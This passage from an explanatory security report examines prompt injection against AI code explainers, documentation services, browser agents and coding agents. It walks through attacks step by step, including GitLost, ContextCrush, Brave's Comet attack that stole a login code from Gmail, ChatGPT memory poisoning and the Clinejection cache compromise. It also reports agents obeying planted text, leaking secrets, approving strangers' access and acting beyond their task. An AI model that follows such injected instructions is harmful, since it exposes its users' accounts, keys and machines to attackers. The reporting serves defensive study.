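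This is relevant to the position that Techzine attributes to GitLab. An assistant that reviews code is supposed to help people decide what to trust. A stranger who controls the review can defeat that purpose, even though steering an answer doesn't directly give anyone access to private files.

A similar dispute arose over GitHub's assistant for VS Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how file names in a project could steer the assistant. The vendor replied that Workspace Trust, a feature in which users say whether they trust a project's files, should deal with the risk, so it didn't consider the behaviour a security issue and planned no fix. This relies on users to judge whether a project is trustworthy, which may be why they are asking the assistant for help.

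### Findings from 2026

Security researchers found more leaks in the same product families in 2026, although the best-documented cases involve agents that do more than explain content. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a GitHub issue whose text steered Copilot into exposing an access key in an online programming environment. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that three agents running on GitHub revealed secret keys through comments or code changes on the site.

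*GitLost* describes a July 2026 attack that closely resembles rogerace's. Levi, who works for the security company Noma, tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that lets an AI agent respond to events in a repository. In a public repository, he opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent read a file in a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

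The attack depended on the workflow being configured so that it could post comments and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. A team could prevent this particular leak by giving the workflow access only to the public repository, but not by disabling images.

There is less evidence about the explaining assistants. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists a flaw in Copilot Chat from June, with a severity of 6.5, that could disclose information. An attack required some action by the user, and an official fix was available. The listing doesn't identify the cause, so the flaw may not have involved prompt injection.

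GitLab also fixed a leak in Duo Workflows, its agent service, that summer. Debian's *CVE-2026-12053* attributes the leak to insufficient output filtering, and SecurityWeek rates it as high severity. The title of Tenable's *gitlab CVE-2026-15077* (July 2026) refers to input that GitLab failed to neutralise before using it to prompt a language model. The wording points more directly to prompt injection but doesn't identify the affected feature or the harm.

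### Did anyone use these attacks?

The leaks described in these accounts come from researchers' tests, and none of the accounts documents an attacker stealing data from a real user of Duo or Copilot Chat. STAR Labs lists the June 2026 flaw as "not exploited", and *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) says there were no confirmed real-world attacks using GitLost.

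The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists CamoLeak in its incident database on the evidence of the researcher's proof of concept. The entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, nevertheless classifies it as an "AI incident", and an AI-generated explanation in the entry describes the harm as "realized, not just potential". The OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025) more clearly attributes the attacks to researchers.

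The lack of confirmed victims is only moderately reassuring. Someone whose code leaked through an invisible image would have had little reason to suspect it, because the requests looked like ordinary page loading. GitHub and GitLab could investigate more easily, because hidden comments remain in the stored text. They could search old issues and pull requests for instructions aimed at their assistants. The public accounts of Duo and CamoLeak don't mention such a search.

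## Public repository explainers and documentation services

GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat could leak private code because they read with the user's permissions. Some newer services explain only public repositories and don't need those permissions. They give an attacker little to steal, so the main danger is a false explanation.

The AI company Cognition launched one of these services, DeepWiki, in May 2025 as a free version of a feature in its coding agent, Devin. According to Cognition's *DeepWiki* (2025), a reader only has to replace "github.com" with "deepwiki.com" in a repository's address. The site then shows documentation that a language model generated from the code, with summaries, diagrams and links to the source files. Readers can also ask questions about the project.

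Google followed with Code Wiki in November 2025. *Introducing Code Wiki* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) says the service scans the whole codebase and regenerates the documentation after each change.

### Who asks for a page, and who can influence it

Cognition had indexed more than 50,000 popular repositories before it launched DeepWiki, and anyone can add other public repositories. Its launch post doesn't mention any need for the repository owner's consent. In *AI-generated OpenRefine documentation on DeepWiki*, a member of the OpenRefine forum describes looking up the project, an open-source data tool, and finding that DeepWiki already had documentation for it.

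Both companies describe their source material as the code in the repository and don't mention issues or comments. If the services leave those out, an outsider has less influence than on Duo or Copilot Chat, where a comment was enough, because an attacker would have to get a change accepted into someone else's project. But anyone can create a project, or copy a popular one, and submit it to the service.

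Cognition lets repository owners instruct DeepWiki's model through a settings file in the repository. The file can hold up to 100 notes on what to emphasise, each up to 10,000 characters long. It can also list the pages to create, and DeepWiki then creates exactly the pages listed. The feature exists because the automatic process can miss important parts of large repositories, but a dishonest owner could use it to leave out the code that a reader most needs to know about. Cognition's guide covers both the free and paid versions and doesn't limit the file to either.

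This case doesn't clearly fit the definition of prompt injection. Cognition, DeepWiki's developer, has invited the instructions, so a model that follows them isn't going against Cognition's wishes. It may still be going against the wishes of the reader, who wanted to know what the code does.

### One stored page, many readers

DeepWiki and Code Wiki show everyone the same stored page, whereas a browser assistant writes a new summary for each person who asks. An injection that alters the stored page therefore affects all of its readers, and the attacker can open the page to check whether the injection worked.

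If the page came out clean, the attacker can change the repository and wait for a new version. If each of $k$ versions had an independent chance $r$ of following the planted instruction, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

which is about 55% for 20 versions at the 3.9% rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text. Versions based on the same text wouldn't be independent, but an attacker would change the wording each time. They could hold off attracting readers until the page said what they wanted.

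Storing explanations also helps defenders. A project's maintainers can read its DeepWiki pages at any time, and one correction reaches every later reader except those who find an old copy elsewhere. When Copilot Chat gives a user a false answer, probably nobody else sees it.

### Errors that nobody planted

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on DeepWiki or Code Wiki. Snyk's *deep-wiki* (2026), an automated warning from the security company, covers an add-on that lets agents consult DeepWiki. It rates the risk as medium because text from any public repository could influence the agent, but it does not report that anyone has exploited this.

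The documented complaints are about ordinary mistakes. In *"AI" slop claiming to be "documentation"*, a member of the Scala programming language forum calls most of the details on Scala's DeepWiki page "plain wrong" and objects that there is no simple official way to have a project removed. The member doesn't identify a specific error, and another member asked for one that could be checked against the source code. Nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone planted text to mislead the model.

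The maintainer of a tool named Codebook, blopker, described a more specific case. DeepWiki presented an extension for the code editor VS Code as the main way to use Codebook. The repository contained code for the extension, but blopker had never published it and it didn't work. Codebook's own documentation didn't mention it.

DeepWiki described real code but got its importance wrong, so the error was not caused by an injection. The error could still have helped an attacker, who might have published a malicious extension under a similar name and waited for readers to search for it. Blopker also worries that search engines and bots will repeat the error.

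### How names and comments mislead a model

An explainer has to work out what code is for, and programmers record much of that in names and comments, which do not affect how the program runs. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names of variables and methods but left the program's structure alone. In its opening example, a model described the purpose of the original code but could only narrate the renamed version line by line.

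That result shows that models rely on names, but a misleading name might make a model's answers worse without pushing them toward what the name suggests. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) measures how much performance falls and separately tests whether the answers shift toward the misleading name's meaning. An attacker cares about the second effect, because readers may believe a wrong explanation if it is fluent, whereas a confused one puts them off.

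Comments can contradict the code they describe. *CodeCrash* (2025) used GPT-4o to write plausible but false comments and inserted them beside loops, conditions, assignments and other parts of programs. One example states that a variable never receives any data. A reader could see that such a comment was wrong by checking the surrounding code, yet the paper's subtitle describes language models as fragile to this kind of text.

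*ALIBI* (2026) provides the best evidence on hiding a danger in code. It tested systems that use language models to look for security flaws. An attacking program wrote comments tailored to each piece of code and adapted them to the detector, which consistently led the detectors to drop flaws they had correctly reported before.

One of the detectors stages a debate between several model roles, including a security researcher, a code author and a review board. In an example from the paper, the researcher noticed that the code used a value without checking that it existed, which can crash a program. The code author cited a comment claiming that another part of the program guaranteed the value. The board accepted the comment without requiring anyone to verify it, and called the researcher's concern "speculative". The comment made a claim about the code and gave the model no instructions.

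These tests suggest that training a model to ignore planted instructions would solve only part of the problem, because a false comment can mislead a model without containing an instruction. The tests used code-reasoning tasks and flaw detectors, so they don't measure DeepWiki's error rate.

### From a repository to a developer's decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer needs a library that reads data from a certain make of weather station. An attacker has copied a legitimate library into a new repository and added a module that sends configuration files to an outside server. In a comment above the module, the attacker describes it as error reporting that is off by default. The attacker has also left a note deep in the documentation folder asking documentation tools to list a second package, which the attacker controls, as required for installation.

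The attacker submits the repository to an explainer, checks the result, and adjusts the note until the second package appears. Then they recommend the library on a forum.

The developer opens the generated documentation and finds an accurate overview and diagram, because most of the code does what it claims to do. But the documentation describes the upload module as optional error reporting, and its installation section names two packages. The developer chooses this library over another that does the same job because it is explained better than the other, which has only a short README. The developer then installs the two packages, which lets the attacker's code read the developer's files.

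The explainer never had private data in its context. The data was on the developer's computer, and the explanation persuaded the developer to give the attacker access. A link to a fake download page would have worked in much the same way.

The developer had some chances to notice. The project's README doesn't mention the second package, and the package registry would probably show that it was new and had few users. The link beside the error-reporting description leads to the real module, but that module also contains the false comment, so the developer would have to read the code underneath it.

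Only the note about the second package is a prompt injection. A model that ignored that note would have left out the package but could still have repeated the lie about the upload module.

### When a coding agent reads the explanation

Another model may read a generated explanation. Cognition's *DeepWiki MCP* describes a free connection that requires no login and lets agents list a repository's documentation topics, read the pages or ask a question. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to data and tools. A developer can therefore tell a coding agent to look up a library on DeepWiki before writing code that uses the library.

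This makes a second-order injection possible. Text in the repository affects the model that writes the documentation, and the documentation then affects the agent. Let $r_1$ be the chance that the planted request survives into the stored page, and $r_2$ the chance that an agent reading the page acts on it. Before anyone has generated the page, the attack as a whole succeeds with probability

$$r_1 \times r_2$$

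If $r_1$ were 10% and $r_2$ were 40%, their product would be 4%. But the attacker has to get past the first model only once. After the request is on the page, the 40% rate applies to every agent that reads it.

The first model may weaken an attack by rewriting it. Ye and colleagues found that hostile text lost most of its effect when they kept its argument but removed its characteristic style, and a documentation tool could make that kind of change incidentally. A false statement that a project requires a certain package would survive rewriting much better, because it doesn't depend on particular wording. The agent would also receive it as documentation from a service the developer had chosen, with no sign of who first wrote it.

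The same thing could happen inside a single product. Code Wiki's chat assistant uses the generated wiki as its context, so it can repeat the wiki's errors.

### The Context Hub test

Nobody seems to have measured the whole chain on DeepWiki, but a March 2026 test measured the last step on a similar service called Context Hub. It supplies coding agents with documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which programs use other companies' services. Andrew Ng, founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, had launched it about two weeks before the results appeared, according to InfoWorld's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*. People submit the documents as pull requests, and agents fetch them on demand.

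Mickey Shmueli describes the test in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, where he discloses that he develops LAP, a competing tool. He wrote two guides, one for the bank-connection service Plaid and one for the payment service Stripe. Each guide included a nonexistent package in its installation steps and code examples, and told the agent to add the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidelines that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads at the start of later sessions.

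Shmueli served the guides from his own computer and never uploaded them to Context Hub. He gave Claude Code the same task for each guide with three Anthropic models, four effort settings and ten runs per setting, which makes 240 runs. A script then searched the resulting files for the package's name. Each row of the table covers 40 runs:

| Model and guide | Fake package in the project | Guidelines file changed | User warned |
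|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three, added the package every time and never warned the user. Sonnet's rate over both guides was 44%; the 53% in LAP's summary is for the Plaid guide alone. In some sessions Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway. Some summarisers in the test by Khodayari and colleagues similarly identified an instruction and still followed it.

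Sonnet did better with more effort, adding the package in 11 of 40 runs on the two higher effort settings, compared with 24 of 40 on the two lower ones. More effort made no difference to Haiku.

Opus, the largest model, never put the package in the code or the list of packages to install, but with the Stripe guide it wrote the package into the project's guidelines file in 15 runs. Developers normally save that file with the project, so later agents and colleagues would find the false requirement among the project's rules. Shmueli calls this persistence and considers it the hardest part to defend against. But he reset the project after every run, so the test doesn't show how often a later session would have acted on the guideline.

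The instructions to the agent probably raised all these rates. In every run, the system prompt included an instruction to follow the setup steps in the documentation, and in the Stripe runs the user also asked the agent to follow the guide. No runs without these instructions were included for comparison. A developer might well give such instructions, but an agent that consulted the guide unprompted might have been more careful. The two guides also differed in structure, so the results don't show that Stripe's greater fame caused the difference in rates.

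The attack also depends on a maintainer accepting the poisoned guide, which Shmueli didn't test, and he gives no merge rate. He writes that maintainers merged documentation within hours, and that some core team members merged their own contributions almost immediately, while three proposed security fixes had received no review. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) argues that in software projects generally, changes to documentation alone often get merged automatically because they look harmless.

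In Shmueli's test, the agent asked for a particular guide and received the poisoned one. An assistant that searches a large collection will usually find unpoisoned documents as well. *ImportSnare* (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model recommend a false version of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. With the model DeepSeek-v3, the attack's success rate began to rise once more than 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib were poisoned, which was only 0.01% of the whole collection. This threshold comes from one package, but if it held more widely, obscure libraries would be much easier targets, because a single poisoned document is 5% of the total when only 20 documents mention a library.

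### ContextCrush and the instructions that maintainers may give

Context7, a service from Upstash, also supplies documentation to coding agents. Its "Custom Rules" feature let a library's maintainer add instructions for the assistants that used the documentation. In February 2026, researchers at Noma, the security company behind GitLost, found that Context7 passed these rules to agents exactly as written. They named the flaw ContextCrush.

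Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* explains that an attacker needed only a GitHub account to register a library and write rules for it. The rules then reached any AI assistant that looked up the library. In Noma's demonstration, they led an assistant to send out secret keys from a developer's computer and delete files. Noma reported the flaw on February 18, and on February 23 Upstash deployed a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

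Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) reproduces the detailed scores, which show no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to the systems connected to it. A flaw in a documentation service can therefore endanger its users without harming the service.

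Before ContextCrush, Backslash Security warned that Context7's safety depended on whether its outside sources were trustworthy. Upstash tries to measure this with a trust score, which affects which libraries the service favours in a search. Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* lists the signals used for repositories, including the account's age, its followers and the stars on its projects. Noma pointed out that attackers can manipulate signals like these, and an attacker can also gain control of an honest user's account.

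Shannon also describes a two-stage check for prompt injection in submitted documentation. Context7 states in its own documentation that a classifier examines each piece of text from public sources and that the service doesn't index anything the classifier flags.

Custom rules are harder to screen because they are supposed to be instructions. A filter can reject a rule about sending out secret keys, since no library's documentation needs such a rule. But a rule that tells the assistant to install a companion package looks the same whether an honest maintainer or an attacker wrote it, so the filter would have to determine whether the package itself is safe.

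## Browser assistants that hold the user's logins: Perplexity Comet

A browser assistant works in the browser where the user is signed in to email, a bank and perhaps an employer's systems. If it can open pages and fill in forms, it can do so on all of those sites. DeepWiki and Context7, by contrast, read public text and have no access to their readers' accounts.

The AI company Perplexity released such a browser, Comet, in July 2025. Its assistant sits in a side panel and can operate the browser much as a person would. That month, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own assistant, found that users could lose their Perplexity accounts to an attacker by asking Comet for a summary. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the attack.

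### From a forum comment to a stolen account

In Brave's demonstration, the user opens a post on the forum site Reddit and presses Comet's button for summarising the page. A comment under the post contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. Comet sent page text to its model without separating it from the user's request, so the assistant followed the comment:

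1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It went to a Perplexity login page and requested a one-time password, which Perplexity sent to that address.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the password.

The attacker could then log in as the user, who had done nothing after pressing the button. One-time passwords usually expire quickly, so a real attacker would have to be watching the thread. Chaikin and Sahib don't give a success rate.

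As in rogerace's attack on GitLab Duo, the data left in a public reply, so the attacker didn't need a server.

### Why the separation between websites failed

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. A page's origin, $o(w)$, is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number in its address. When a script on page $w_k$ tries to read data that belongs to page $w_s$, the browser allows it only if

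$$o(w_k) = o(w_s)$$

A script on Reddit therefore can't read Gmail, even if both are open in neighbouring tabs. The policy doesn't restrict people, who can copy a line from an email and paste it into a forum.

Comet treated the assistant's clicks like the user's own. The browser would have blocked a script on Reddit from reading Gmail's data, but it let the assistant open Gmail, even though the instruction to do so came from a stranger's comment. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares injected text to a script that runs in the agent. The text takes effect automatically, as a script does, but it can reach any site the user can.

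The assistant carried information between sites, because what it read on one site stayed in its context when it moved to the next. It also acted with the user's permissions, because the browser attaches login cookies to each request regardless of who decided to make it.

Websites defend against requests triggered by other sites by accepting only those that come from their own forms. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, points out that this doesn't help against a misled agent, because the agent opens the site's genuine form and submits it.

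Wang and colleagues tested how often agents carry private data from one site to another. An agent first handled private details on one page, such as an insurance or email account. It then did an ordinary task on a second page, where planted text asked for those details. The researchers had to test Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser by hand, so they ran each of 50 site pairings only three times. Atlas leaked the details in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92.

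Atlas's leaks ranged from 12 of 30 runs on imitation GitHub pages to 29 of 30 on imitation Google Forms, perhaps because forms normally ask for information. These rates are a poor guide to how often Brave's attack would work, because the pages were synthetic and the agent already had the private details in its context. In Brave's attack, the agent had to fetch them.

### The same request in a plain chatbot

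Suppose someone gives the text of the same Reddit page to a chatbot that can only write answers, and makes the same request:

| | Chatbot that only writes | Comet in Brave's test |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise this page | Summarise this page |
| Text from the page | The post and its comments | The post and its comments |
| What the model can do if it obeys | Write a misleading answer | Open sites, read them and post |
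| Private data within reach | The conversation | Accounts the user is signed in to |
| How data can leave | A link or image in the answer | Also any form or comment box the user can use |
| What the user must still do | Usually believe or click something | Nothing |

The hidden comment might work on both models equally often. The chatbot could pass on a phishing link, but it couldn't fetch the password from Gmail.

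The user had no reason to expect the difference, because "summarise" sounds like a request only to read. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open someone's email and send messages in order to summarise a Reddit discussion, and it clearly doesn't. They want browsers to keep agent features separate from ordinary browsing so that nobody can switch them on by accident.

### Whether the fix held

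Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix on July 27, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. On August 13 the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published its account on August 20. After further tests, Brave added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here", and reported the problem again.

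Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Both companies may have been right, if Perplexity meant the demonstrated attack and Brave meant others like it.

Perplexity knew about this kind of attack before it launched Comet. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes what the auditors found in April 2025. Each of their exploits began with a request to summarise a page and ended with the user's Gmail messages being sent to an outside server. In one, the auditors wrote a page that presented its text as spread over several web addresses, one of which redirected the assistant to Gmail.

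Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Three months later, Brave reached the same mailbox with different text. The auditors had found that one fake warning worked only while it contained accidental spelling mistakes. Once they corrected the mistakes, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent. If such a small change can decide the outcome, blocking one version of an attack provides little evidence that the next will fail, which may explain why fixing known attacks didn't prevent new ones.

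Brave later injected instructions into Comet through a screenshot containing text too faint for a person to see. Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that indirect prompt injection is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

Browser agents also encounter injections outside laboratories. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, including Polley, 2026) examines pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters and sampling produced about 1.1 million distinct candidates. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages judged to contain real injections in at least four of the six votes. They don't report how many pages the agent read altogether, so the share containing injections can't be calculated, and the count doesn't show how many of the injections worked.

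### What memory adds

Brave's attack ended when the assistant posted its reply. If an assistant has long-term memory, a single summary can cause harm for much longer.

ChatGPT can store facts about a user, which it adds to the developer's instructions in later conversations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) reports that, as a precaution, OpenAI had a second model, SearchGPT, read web pages for ChatGPT without access to these stored facts.

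Tenable's researchers put instructions in a comment on a blog they had created and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended its answer with new ones for ChatGPT. These appeared in ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them, which made this a second-order injection. A display fault could hide the instructions from the user.

The researchers also used this route to make ChatGPT store a memory with an instruction to leak private information in every answer. OpenAI's check on addresses should have stopped the leak, but it allowed addresses from the search engine Bing, whose result links redirect to other sites. The researchers couldn't alter those links, so they leaked data through the choice of which of them to display, as in CamoLeak.

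One successful injection can store an instruction that leaks data from every later conversation until the user notices it. Closing the page or starting a new chat doesn't help, but deleting the memory entry should stop the leak. Tenable's screenshot shows a "Memory updated" notice, but the user has to connect it with a blog post they may have forgotten.

Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o and confirmed several of its other findings on GPT-5. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* says Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on December 30, 2024, then asked for an update six times, and it lists the flaw as unpatched. That status may be out of date, since *HackedGPT* says Tenable later worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven problems it had found.

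### Signed-out modes and limits on sites

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent operates on sensitive sites. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of Brave's researchers, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

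A signed-out agent would have stopped Brave's attack at the first step, since it couldn't have opened the Perplexity account page. It also couldn't have read Gmail or posted to Reddit. It can summarise a public forum page just as well as a signed-in agent, but it can't summarise a mailbox, and people have to remember to choose signed-out mode.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's different approach. For each task, a separate component selects the relevant origins. In the full design, the agent can read all of these origins but can click and type on only some of them. The component receives no text from web pages, so a comment can't influence it directly. If the user asks for a summary of a Reddit page, the component should not allow access to Gmail, which is irrelevant to the task.

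The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Even the full design might not have prevented the reply on Reddit, because Reddit was relevant to the task. For such cases, Chrome has a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. That protects it from hostile text but also gives it less information to judge an action that looks reasonable.

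### OpenAI on whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever ...". It said the nature of the problem makes firm security guarantees difficult, but that it was optimistic about continuing to reduce the risk.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The model writes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the model uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

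OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more confident, which makes the admission more credible. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) cites experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". The comparison with scams is reasonable, but people can bank online despite scams partly because banks limit transfers and reverse some of them. The comparison therefore supports restricting what an agent can do as much as it supports training the agent to resist prompt injection.

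### Will the user read the question?

OpenAI says the Atlas agent is designed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email, although its account of the resignation letter doesn't mention the agent asking. Chrome asks before the agent opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and tries to ask before it pays or sends messages. Evoke Security (2025) lists a similar step for Comet.

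In Brave's attack, a confirmation prompt that displayed the reply before posting it would have shown the user's email address and a login code. Many users would probably have refused, but a person who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. The share of thefts prevented would equal the share of users who refused, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often users of browser agents approve or refuse such requests.

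Asking users more often covers more attacks but probably also raises the approval rate. Wang and colleagues built a defence, SOPGuard, that asks whenever an agent is about to write data from one site into another. It reduced violations in their tests to zero, but they don't count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the result doesn't cover thefts that users approve by mistake. Google asks about fewer actions. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, gives the examples of finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction and sending a mass email.

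The user may also lack the information to answer a confirmation prompt well. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* reports tests by the security company Guardio, in which Comet bought a watch from a fake shop and followed a phishing email to a site that asked for bank details. Guardio objected that the user never sees the suspicious page or email. A prompt that names only the shop and the price wouldn't show the user what made them suspicious.

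An agent can also press an approval button meant for the user. Hossen asked agents to summarise a page containing a two-sentence note, which claimed that work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agents followed the link and approved a stranger's request for access to the account. In a second scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive billing data. Across both scenarios, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 undefended runs. Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access, but 7 of 10 approvals still went through.

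The test sites didn't require a password or any other confirmation outside the page, though a real service might. Still, the result shows that a click on a web page's button doesn't prove a person consented when an agent is using the browser, so the browser has to request consent somewhere the agent can't click.

Hossen's own defence gives the service a list of the access that the task authorises before the agent starts, and the service rejects everything else, so the protection doesn't depend on the user's attention. In 70 attack runs the agents still sent the request, and the service refused it every time. All 73 runs with a properly authorised request succeeded. For a summary the list is empty, so the user isn't asked anything. But each website would have to support such lists, and a real product would need a reliable way to create them from the user's instructions.

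## Tools that read and also run commands: coding agents and issue-sorting bots

A browser assistant can do roughly what a signed-in person can do on a website, but a coding agent can do more because it runs commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can open files, install software and start programs, normally with the same permissions as the developer who launched them. Developers also use these agents to understand unfamiliar projects, so an agent that reads a stranger's text can also run commands on the same machine.

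### From "explain this" to running a stranger's program

A project's README is documentation, but much of it is usually a list of steps, such as installing packages, running a script and then starting the program. People who want to use the project follow these steps line by line, while people who only want to know what it is skip them. Whether the same text works as a description or as a set of instructions therefore depends on why the reader opened it.

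An agent can go from reading code to running it within a single request. Suppose a developer asks how an unfamiliar program handles bad input. The agent could answer by reading the code, but running the program is more reliable. The program won't start without its packages, so the agent installs them. With npm, the usual installer for JavaScript software, a package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, and Willison (2026) points out that such a script can run any code. The developer's question can therefore lead to a stranger's code running under the developer's account.

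Permission prompts are supposed to let users stop a coding agent before it acts on injected instructions. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But a prompt to install a project's packages looks routine, and approving it covers whatever those packages contain.

### 314 planted texts

In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured how often coding editors carry out actions that an outsider has planted. They wrote 314 short texts, each asking for one action from a public library of security tests. The actions cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers reworded any description that made a hostile purpose obvious.

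They put each text in a rule file, which holds a project's standing instructions for the AI editor. Developers often copy these files from the internet. A program then opened the project, prompted the editor to tidy the code according to the rules, and logged the commands the editor ran over the next three minutes. Both editors had permission to run commands without asking for approval.

Cursor, left to choose its own model, attempted the planted action in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on which of five projects it was working on. The researchers compared editors and models on one of the five:

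| Editor and model | Planted action attempted |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 73.9% for the second row and doesn't explain the difference. Gemini followed the injected instructions more often than Claude in Cursor but less often in Copilot, so the software around the model mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models.

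The rates are high partly because the planted texts were in rule files, which an editor is supposed to obey. It should treat a README or a stranger's comment with more suspicion, so 84% is a poor estimate for those. The editors and models also date from mid-2025, and each test ran only once. An attempt counted as a success even if the editor didn't finish the planted action, though in a manual check the editor had fully carried it out in about 90% of the successes.

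However, the attackers in this test made little effort, using plain descriptions in a single template. The template mattered a great deal. In a smaller test with 20 of the texts, the original template worked 15 times, one cut-down version worked once, and another never worked. The user's request mattered much less. Even when it didn't mention the rule file, the editor found the file and followed the planted text in at least 18 of 20 cases.

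Liu and colleagues also tested whether stopping the editor from running commands would help. They changed the texts so that the harmful action went into the project's source code instead, and in 277 of 314 cases the editor produced a file that contained it. The code would then run whenever the developer ran the program, and no prompt would appear, because running one's own program is ordinary.

### How an issue title reached Cline's release credentials

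Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a bot to their GitHub repository to read new issues and give a first response. The bot used Claude, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. It could also run shell commands.

Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. A title could therefore include an instruction to install a package containing a script. When he tried this on his own copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

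GMO Flatt Security warns that the default permissions of Claude's GitHub integration are dangerous for a job that reads untrusted text. Cline had narrowed them so that its bot could read the code and write on issues but not change the code. The bot also had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Cline's bot did not have the publishing credentials, but Cline's nightly release job did, and the two shared a cache. GitHub provides this storage so that automated jobs can reuse saved files instead of downloading the same packages every night. A program running in the bot's job could replace cached files that the release job would later load.

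So only one link in the chain was a prompt injection:

| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| A stranger's title enters the prompt | Anyone could trigger the bot |
| The bot installs the stranger's package | The injection |
| The package's script runs | The bot had a shell, and installers run such scripts |
| The script replaces saved files | The two jobs shared a cache |
| The release job exposes its credentials | It loaded saved files without checking who had put them there |
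| The stranger can publish an official release | Credentials for nightly test versions also worked for normal ones |

If the two jobs had been properly separated, Cline would have lost only the key that paid for the bot's use of Claude, and some issues might have been vandalised. But a stranger could exploit the weakness in the cache only by running code in the repository's jobs, and the bot let every GitHub user do that. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that giving a model a shell in such a setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

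### Seven weeks at Cline

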